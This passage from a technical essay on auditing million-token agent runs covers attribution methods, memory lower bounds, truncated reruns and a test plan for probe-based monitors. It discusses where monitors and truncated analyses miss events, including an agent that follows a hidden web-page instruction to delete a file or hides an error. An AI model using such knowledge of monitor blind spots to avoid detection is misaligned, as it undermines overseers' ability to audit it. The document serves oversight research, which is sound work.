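Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some layers and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. If the analyst stores every eighth layer, the eight checkpoints take 29 GB. Recomputing one group of eight layers takes up to another 29 GB, which the next group can reuse. The residual stream then peaks at about 57 GB, roughly a quarter of the original amount. Recomputation adds about one forward pass. A backward pass typically takes twice as long as a forward one, so the total time rises by about a third.

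Checkpointing gives the same gradients, apart from rounding, but its memory use still grows with the length of the text. Liang and colleagues recompute one layer at a time and process attention in small blocks. The memory their method uses also grows in proportion to the text's length, and the number of calculations still grows with the square of that length.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps between input and output. Its nodes are active features, and its connections estimate how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs from transcoder features. About a hundred features were active at each token, and the graphs for even short prompts could have millions of connections. Pruning usually removed nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour, but often left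 hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

At this rate, a 10,000-token context would have a million nodes and up to half a trillion pairs of nodes. In practice, researchers strictly limit the size of these graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026) keeps at most 8,192 and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, a limit shorter than many single tool results. Using one set of features per turn, as Der and colleagues do, makes the graphs much smaller.

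These graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which matters for long contexts. Ameisen and colleagues hold those patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from token 12,000 to token 200,000, but not why the model attended to token 12,000.

### What a cut backward pass misses

If a backward pass over the whole context would take too much memory or compute, an analyst can limit it to a window, such as the last 10,000 tokens. The forward pass should still use the full context so that the activations are correct. Tokens before the window get no attribution, even though they may have had an effect.

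Suppose the agent from the opening example wrote a note at token 150,000 about the instruction, and read the note before acting at token 200,000. A backward pass over the last 10,000 tokens can still reveal the action's direct link to the note if the analyst also computes gradients for the old keys and values in the cache. To show that the instruction led to the note, the analyst needs a second backward pass, starting from the note.

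A faster method divides the text into overlapping windows. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested this on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The windows cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds but lowered the score on a faithfulness test from 0.58 to 0.54. The score could fall much further in a million-token run, where a window covers a far smaller share of the text and more causes lie outside it.

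### Tracing through the model's own text

The note is an example of a general problem. A model that reasons or takes notes often draws on its own recent text, so attribution tends to stop there. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test of this on a single example. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant input tokens that attribution recovered fell from 26% to below 10%.

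The FlashTrace method saves time by treating a long response as one target. An earlier token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, so the method adds up the attention weights first and multiplies the vector by the total once. For a 5,000-token response, this took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

FlashTrace then traces the important reasoning tokens back in the same way. If the answer draws 10% directly from the input and 90% from the reasoning, and the reasoning draws 40% from the input, the input's total share is 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. This second step made almost no difference in Pan and colleagues' ablation, although they say it significantly improves faithfulness. One deletion score rose from 0.127 to 0.128 and the other fell from 0.209 to 0.205, where lower is better.

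Repeated tracing made a much bigger difference for agents. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a statement to the three most relevant earlier turns, then trace each of those turns the same way, stopping at text from the user or the system prompt. When they reach a tool result, they continue from the call that requested it. In one conversation, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single attribution step pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Repeated tracing found the customer's medical reason for cancelling and an earlier request that led to the insurance record.

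Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models wrote the reference answers, although people reviewed a sample. In half of the benchmark's sources, the conversations came from GPT-4.1 and a different model did the tracing, so those results show where the information appears in the transcript but not what GPT-4.1 computed.

An analyst could collect the data for such a trace during the run. When each turn ends, the system saves that turn's average attention to every earlier turn. For 180 turns, this takes 16,110 numbers, or 64 KB. This record links distant points in one pass, but only at the level of whole turns and only through attention.

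### How long the tested contexts are

| Method | Longest context in the reported tests |
|---|---|
| Stream | About 20,000 tokens |
| Resampling for thought anchors | Solutions averaging 4,208 tokens |
| FlashTrace | 4,096 tokens for accuracy, about 10,000 for speed |
| HETA | 2,048 tokens |
| Attribution graphs in CodeCircuit | 550 characters |

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the examples released with FlashTrace, whose retrieval texts are about 1,000 tokens long. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace in all six sets of needle tests. No 2026 work seems to have measured how accurate causal attribution is on contexts above 10,000 tokens, so an analyst of a million-token run has to test the most important links by intervening rather than rely on attribution scores alone.

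### Locate, replay, intervene

No method can test causes at this length with little compute, so the analyst has to narrow the search before testing anything. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest using FlashTrace to find the relevant text and feature graphs to study it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also builds its graphs only for selected reasoning tokens. For a long run, the procedure could be as follows.

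1. Choose the exact tokens to explain, such as a command that deleted a file, and an alternative that the model could have written instead.
2. List perhaps 20 candidate passages, using saved probe scores, the turn-by-turn attention record and a search of the text. *TracLLM* (2025) describes another option, which removes passages and narrows the search according to how the output changes. Include a few random passages as controls.
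3. Rebuild the context that the model had when it wrote the command, including any summaries and missing cache entries. Replay all of it, but save detailed activations only around the command and the candidates.
4. Use gradients with checkpointing to estimate which layers and features matter in those places.
5. Replace each candidate with a neutral passage of the same length, keep the later text fixed, and measure the change in the command's probability relative to the alternative. Then test the candidates in pairs.
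6. If the strongest candidate is the model's own note or summary, make it the new target and repeat from step 2.

For 20 candidates in a context of 250,000 tokens, step 5 takes 20 single tests and 190 pair tests. At 18 seconds each, these take 63 minutes, whereas patching every layer at every token would take almost nine years. The shorter method works only if the real cause is on the list. If no candidate has more effect than the random passages, the analyst should widen the search before concluding that the command had no cause in the text.

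Keeping the later text fixed can also hide the original cause. If the agent copied the hidden instruction into its notes, replacing the web page may barely change the command's probability, because the notes still contain the instruction. To measure the full effect, the analyst has to use resampling again, but for one passage instead of thousands. This means replacing the page and letting the model continue freely from that point many times, with the tools running in a sandbox.

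## Testing whether a truncated analysis agrees with the full one

An analyst who narrows a million tokens to 20 candidate passages assumes that the full trace would have led to the same 20. Reservoirs, probes and feature summaries rest on similar assumptions. A truncated analysis is faithful if it gives the same answer to a question as analysing the full trace would.

A truncated analysis can agree with the full one and still be wrong about the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked SAE features by how much the model's predictions suffered when each one was removed, then retrained the SAEs from other random starting points. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An analyst could therefore get exactly the same top 50 from a 1% sample as from the full trace,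 even though most of those features might not appear if the SAE were retrained.

A truncated analysis can disagree with the full one and still be right. In the Gemini tests, attention probes that averaged over a whole long prompt missed attacks that probes using a ten-token window caught.

An analyst can measure faithfulness by applying the truncated and full analyses to the same run and comparing the results. Checking whether the answer is true also requires labels or interventions.

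### Exact, bounded and unguaranteed analyses

| Class | Example | What the analyst can claim without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact in one pass | Welford's mean and variance | The full-trace answer, apart from rounding |
| Approximate with a proven bound | The "tug-of-war" estimate below | An error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ |
| No guarantee | Stream's search for attention links | Nothing |

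The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe the tug-of-war estimate. One measure of whether a run keeps returning to a few pairs of SAE features or spreads over many is the sum of the squared counts of all pairs. To estimate this sum, the method gives each pair a fixed random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a running total *Z* whenever the pair occurs. The estimate is *Z*².

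If pair A occurs three times and pair B twice, the true answer is 9 + 4 = 13. *Z* is ±5 when the signs match and ±1 when they differ, so the estimate *Z*² is equally likely to be 25 or 1, and its average is 13. One total is very noisy, but the average over 2 / (ε²δ) totals with independent signs meets the bound. Keeping the error within 10%, with a 5% chance of failure, takes 4,000 totals. These need 32 KB, plus a small hash function for each total, even though 13 billion pairs are possible.

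Stream has no such theorem. Its search can skip the block with the strongest link, and its two-token match tests one output without limiting what the search discards.

How closely a truncated analysis is guaranteed to match the full one depends on the question as well as the method. A running mean over a turn gives the exact features of the averaged activation, but no guarantee about which features were active at some point in the turn. Even a bounded error may leave a yes-or-no question unanswered. If an estimate is 0.52 and the error could be 0.05, the true value could be above or below 0.5.

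### Two runs with the same summary

Here are the probe scores from two short runs.

| Run | Scores | Count | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Something changed halfway through run A and stayed changed, while nothing changed in run B. Both runs have the same Welford running state and the same quantiles, including the median and maximum. A CUSUM with *k* = 3 reaches 8 in run A but never passes 2 in run B, so an alarm set at 6 goes off only in run A.

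Keeping a separate mean and variance for each half of the run would distinguish A from B, but not B from a third run, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5, whose halves have the same means and variances as B's. Even a finer summary can't distinguish every run if it has fewer possible values than there are runs. If every score is either 1 or 5, there are 256 possible runs of eight tokens, but a running state of seven bits has only 128 possible values, so some runs must share a state.

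### The INDEX bound

Computer scientists have turned this counting argument into a precise limit. One person, Alice, has a string of *n* bits, and another, Bob, has a position in it. Alice sends a single message without knowing the position, and Bob has to say which bit stands there. This is the INDEX problem. Lecture notes by Beame (2014), *Communication Complexity, Streaming Lower Bounds*, prove that if Bob may be wrong with probability at most δ, the message needs at least

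(1 − *H*(δ)) × *n* bits, where *H*(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

A one-pass analysis has the same constraint as Alice. Suppose each of her bits records whether a feature was on at one token. After the last token, only the running state remains, and it corresponds to her message. If the analyst can later ask about any token, the state must be at least as large as the message Alice needs to send.

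When no errors are allowed, the analyst could ask about every position and rebuild the whole string, so each of the 2^*n* possible strings needs its own state. When errors are allowed, suppose the string is random, so that the analyst starts with *n* bits of uncertainty. If the analyst can use the state to guess each bit with an error rate of δ, at most *H*(δ) bits of uncertainty remain about each one, and at most *n* × *H*(δ) about the whole string. The state has then removed at least *n* − *n* × *H*(δ) bits of uncertainty, so it must contain at least that many bits.

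| Permitted error | Memory for one feature over a million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 125 KB |
| 1% | 115 KB |
| 10% | 66 KB |
| One in three | 10 KB |

The limit still applies to methods that use random seeds or hashes. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) covers the case in which both sides share a random string, and the message still has to grow in proportion to *n*.

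For one feature these sizes are tiny, less than nine activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Storage becomes a problem with many features and runs that don't end. The bound also covers the worst case, in which any on-off pattern is possible, but real features are sparse. If 50 of 163,840 features are active at each token, an ideal code needs about 82 bytes per token to record which ones, or 82 MB per million tokens.

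The difficulty is that the analyst doesn't know during the run which token the question will be about. Beame points out that if Bob could speak first, he would need only log₂ *n* bits to name his position. An analyst who chooses token 412,310 before the run needs 20 bits to remember the choice and one more for the answer. Replaying the run from saved tokens doesn't break the bound, because the saved tokens take up memory that grows with the run. An analyst who accepts coarser answers could keep one count for every 1,000 tokens, which takes memory that also grows, but much more slowly.

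### Re-running a model on the last part of a text

These bounds don't apply to a shortened input. Cutting only the end leaves the remaining activations unchanged, but *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out that fragments processed separately and then joined lack the attention between them.

Auditors often cut the start of a transcript because they have room for only the last part. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested what this loses. They gave five open models texts containing a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code, and processed each text in three ways.

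- With a **rolling cache**, the model reads everything in order but keeps the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens.
- With the **last window**, the model reads only the final 512 tokens, from scratch.
- With the **full prompt**, the model reads and keeps everything its attention rules allow.

The researchers scored four possible answers that the prompt didn't list, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, method and code position. The models answered nearly every full prompt correctly.

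The most informative comparison puts the code at the first token of the final window, just after the phrase "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", so both shortened methods keep the code but drop the phrase. Averaged over the five models, the rolling cache gave the right answer 95.8% of the time and the last window 40.2%. Both methods keep the same 512 tokens, but with the rolling cache, the model had processed the code while the phrase was still available, so the keys and values at the code contained the information that it was the secret.

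Some models could answer even after the code had left the cache. The table shows rolling-cache accuracy when the code was two or ten tokens before the final window.

| Model | Two before, short phrase | Two before, long phrase | Ten before, long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
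| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, 32% is not clearly better than guessing, but most of the other figures in the first two columns are. Later tokens must have picked up the code while they could still attend to it and passed it on. Each layer can carry information up to one window further, so the greatest possible reach is

layers × (window − 1)

With 32 layers and a window of 512, information could travel up to 16,352 tokens, though the actual distance may be shorter.

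A third experiment tested longer distances. The text first announced that a secret code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared 32 to 1,024 tokens later. When the code had left the cache 32 to 256 tokens earlier and the gap between the announcement and the marker was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With a gap of at least 512 tokens, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

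These results contradict Cao and colleagues' claim that ordinary content has no path to the output once a sliding window has dropped it. Their measurements can still be right, because they found recall at chance 2,048 tokens beyond the window's edge, while DeLise and Cromelin tested only up to 256. The weaker models may also have failed because the rolling cache drops the first tokens of the text, which alone made a model's perplexity more than five times as high in Cao and colleagues' tests.

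DeLise and Cromelin used one synthetic task and one window size, and they measured the models' answers rather than their activations. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have sliding-window attention in their published designs. This might explain their success, but the five models differ in many other ways.

The main lesson for an auditor is that a rerun of the last 10,000 tokens may show no sign of an early instruction even though the original activations at those tokens contained it. If the model has only sliding-window layers, the auditor can fix this by starting the rerun one full reach before the passage, about 16,400 tokens in the example, and discarding the warm-up activations. If any layer has full attention, the rerun has to start where the model's context started.

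### How activations differ without earlier text

Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, measured the change in keys and values directly. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read up to about 30 retrieved passages, either together or each on its own with the caches joined afterwards. The second method kept all the text but removed the attention between passages. In the passage with the answer, the keys and values changed by a median of 0.34 to 0.45 of their own size. With the joined caches, the models got wrong 19 to 100% of the questions that needed the passages and that they had answered correctly when reading them together.

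Their next result shows that activations closer to the full trace don't guarantee a conclusion closer to the full one, so the analyst has to compare the conclusions themselves. They repaired the answer passage in two ways, by inserting its exact keys and values from the joint reading, or by recomputing them on top of the joined caches. The recomputed version was 0.23 to 0.30 away from the original, yet it led to more right answers than inserting the exact ones in all seven settings, by 13 to 38 percentage points. Four of the seven differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

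In *AgentKVShift*, Pandey, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that much of the change within a passage is a single offset shared by all its tokens, with smaller variation from token to token. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove this offset. If a rerun without earlier text raises every probe score by 0.5, and single scores have a standard deviation of 2, averaging 10,000 independent tokens reduces the standard error to 0.02 but leaves the 0.5 offset unchanged.

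A shared offset is easy to estimate. Pandey and colleagues recomputed 10% of the tokens in full context and shifted the others by the average difference. On questions about long dialogues, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1 with this correction, compared with 0.339 after full recomputation. It scored 0.178 with an earlier method that recomputes the same share of tokens but leaves the rest unchanged. An analyst who saved every thousandth activation during the original run could try the same correction on a shortened rerun, though nobody seems to have tested it on probe scores.

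The SAE features active at a word can change a lot when only a few words are added before it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active at a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active at the same noun after one to five adjectives. Typically, 20–60% of the original features were no longer active. Some of this change is legitimate, since a yellow shovel should be represented differently from a shovel. But among the lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had values near zero at the noun, so many may have only fallen just below the activation threshold. Comparing which features are active can therefore make two analyses look more different than comparing feature strengths would.

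Most predictions hardly need distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at next words that a model predicted correctly and confidently, in texts of up to 7,000 tokens. For 75–80% of these words, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens. Matching its full set of probabilities took more context. A rerun on shortened text could therefore agree with the original on four tokens in five and fail on those that depend on the deleted text.

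To find those tokens, Vakilian and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities given the full text with its probabilities given only the last 32 tokens. A large difference identified 80–90% of the cases that needed long context and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. An analyst can then measure agreement separately at the flagged tokens. The method masks attention to the early text but leaves token positions unchanged, so it also separates the effect of missing text from the effect of new positions.

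### A test plan

The times below are for Kimi K2 Thinking on one server, at Goodfire's prefill speed of 14,000 tokens a second.

| Test | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full against truncated, with all layers | 300 runs of 20,000 tokens | 7 minutes |
| Disagreement against length, with one layer | 300 runs of 250,000 tokens | 90 minutes |
| Planted events | 500 pairs of runs at each of five depths | 25 hours |
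| Replay of random long runs | 300 runs of a million tokens | 6 hours |
| Interventions on causal claims | 59 claims, two replays each | 35 minutes |

The truncated and full analyses should be compared on runs short enough to store in full. A full trace of 20,000 tokens takes 17.5 GB, and the analyst can delete each trace before making the next. Both analyses should read the same saved activations, so that any disagreement comes from the method and not from differences in how the activations were captured.

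The analyst should count disagreements run by run, because two probes can both be right 95% of the time and be wrong about different runs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, and found that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. On prompts, fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. Replaying some runs twice gives a similar baseline for the analyst's own system, and a truncated analysis can't be expected to agree with the full one more often than the two replays agree with each other.

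A check that the software hasn't already cut the inputs is also useful. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that compared pairs of conversations differing only in the final reply. The tokenizer cut long texts at the end, which made the two conversations identical in 649 of 8,000 pairs, and the scoring rule counted each of those pairs as an error. The reported accuracy was 56.5%, but it was 61.5% on the pairs that still differed.

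Plotting disagreement against run length can show whether it rises steadily as runs get longer. Because later text can't change earlier activations, one replay of a 250,000-token run also supplies the full trace for its first 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and so on. Using the same runs at every length keeps differences between tasks from affecting the curve. Storing one layer's activations takes 3.6 GB per run. Small differences between points mean little, since 6 disagreements in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

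Most runs contain nothing alarming, so two analyses can agree on all of those runs and still differ on every real event. To test for this, the analyst can insert a known event, such as an instruction to hide an error, at points 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the way through the run. Cao and colleagues used 500 examples at each distance, which gives the detection rate a standard error of about one percentage point if the method finds 95% of them. Each run needs a matching run that differs only in the event. Following their protocol, the analyst would also add similar but harmless passages, events that a later message cancels, and checks for events that never happened. Whoever sets the thresholds should not know what has been planted.

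**Replay a random sample of long runs.** Here the analyst compares the result recorded live with the full answer from a replay, which brings in dropped tokens, context resets and every other fault of the real system. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

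No disagreement in 300 runs therefore means, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about 1%.

| Disagreements found | Upper limit from 300 runs | Runs needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

The analyst has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes the limit invalid. The sample size is the number of runs, since three hundred positions in one run are not independent and give no information about other runs. The limit is also an average over the runs sampled. If an agent misbehaves in one run in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that a random 300 include no such run, so flagged runs need to be sampled separately.

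When the truncated analysis identifies a passage as a cause of a command, the analyst can check this by replacing the passage and replaying the run, as in the search for causes described earlier. If 59 randomly chosen claims all pass this test, at most 5% of such claims are false, again with 95% confidence. Running the same test on passages that the analysis did not identify gives a rough estimate of how many causes it misses.

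Peng and colleagues give a reason to test passages in groups too. Restoring the original keys and values of one competing passage changed accuracy significantly in only 2 of 24 cases, while restoring all of them raised it significantly in 10 of 12 settings. Their model of this effect adds up contributions to the odds of a wrong answer. If accuracy is 40% with nothing restored and 80% with everything restored, restoring a random half gives

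1 / accuracy = 0.5 × (1 / 0.4) + 0.5 × (1 / 0.8) = 1.875

or 53%, not the 60% halfway between. Restoring half of 16 passages would recover a third of the loss, and restoring one would recover almost nothing. An analyst who tested them singly could conclude that none of them mattered.

### Whether short runs say anything about long ones

These results for up to 20,000 tokens may not hold for a million, because some faults appear only in longer runs. For example, accumulators stop growing, contexts reset, and a brief event has less effect on an average.

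If a result changes little over short lengths, that is only limited evidence that it will hold over much longer ones. Luo and colleagues trained their persistent SAE on texts of 32 to 512 tokens and found that the learned persistence changed little. The median rose by about 0.03, to 0.151, and the 95th percentile by about 0.11, to 0.502. That is stable enough for their purpose, but a million tokens is 11 doublings beyond 512. If the 95th percentile kept rising at the same rate per doubling, it would reach 0.80. I see no particular reason to expect that, but the results from short texts don't rule it out.

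How much the objection matters depends on the class of analysis. An exact or bounded method needs no extrapolation if its conditions hold and the analyst has dealt with rounding. An analysis of one layer can be tested on fairly long runs, because a million tokens take 14.3 GB to store. The objection is strongest for analyses of all layers, of attention and of causes, where nobody can store the full trace of a long run. Even there, the replayed sample is direct evidence about long runs if the full analysis can process a replay piece by piece.

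The limit on disagreement may not hold for runs longer than any tested. An analyst can report it together with the longest run length tested, for example at most 1% disagreement on runs of up to a million tokens, and repeat the test on longer runs once agents start producing them.

### What replay can settle

| Question about a finished run | Does replay answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was this feature on at token 412,310? | Yes, apart from small numerical differences |
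| Would the probe have raised an alarm in a stretch that the queue dropped? | Yes |
| Did the live summary match the full trace? | Yes |
| Would the agent have acted differently without this web page? | No, the model has to continue freely from a changed text, many times |
| Does this probe detect deception or only talk of deception? | No, the full trace uses the same probe |
| What did a model compute whose weights the analyst can't get? | No |

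The first three answers depend on a complete log of the model's context. If the log has gaps, the truncated analysis could be more accurate than the replay, so the analyst should check the log before concluding that the summary is wrong. If the activations saved at every thousandth token match the replay up to a context reset and differ after it, the analyst has probably rebuilt that reset wrongly.
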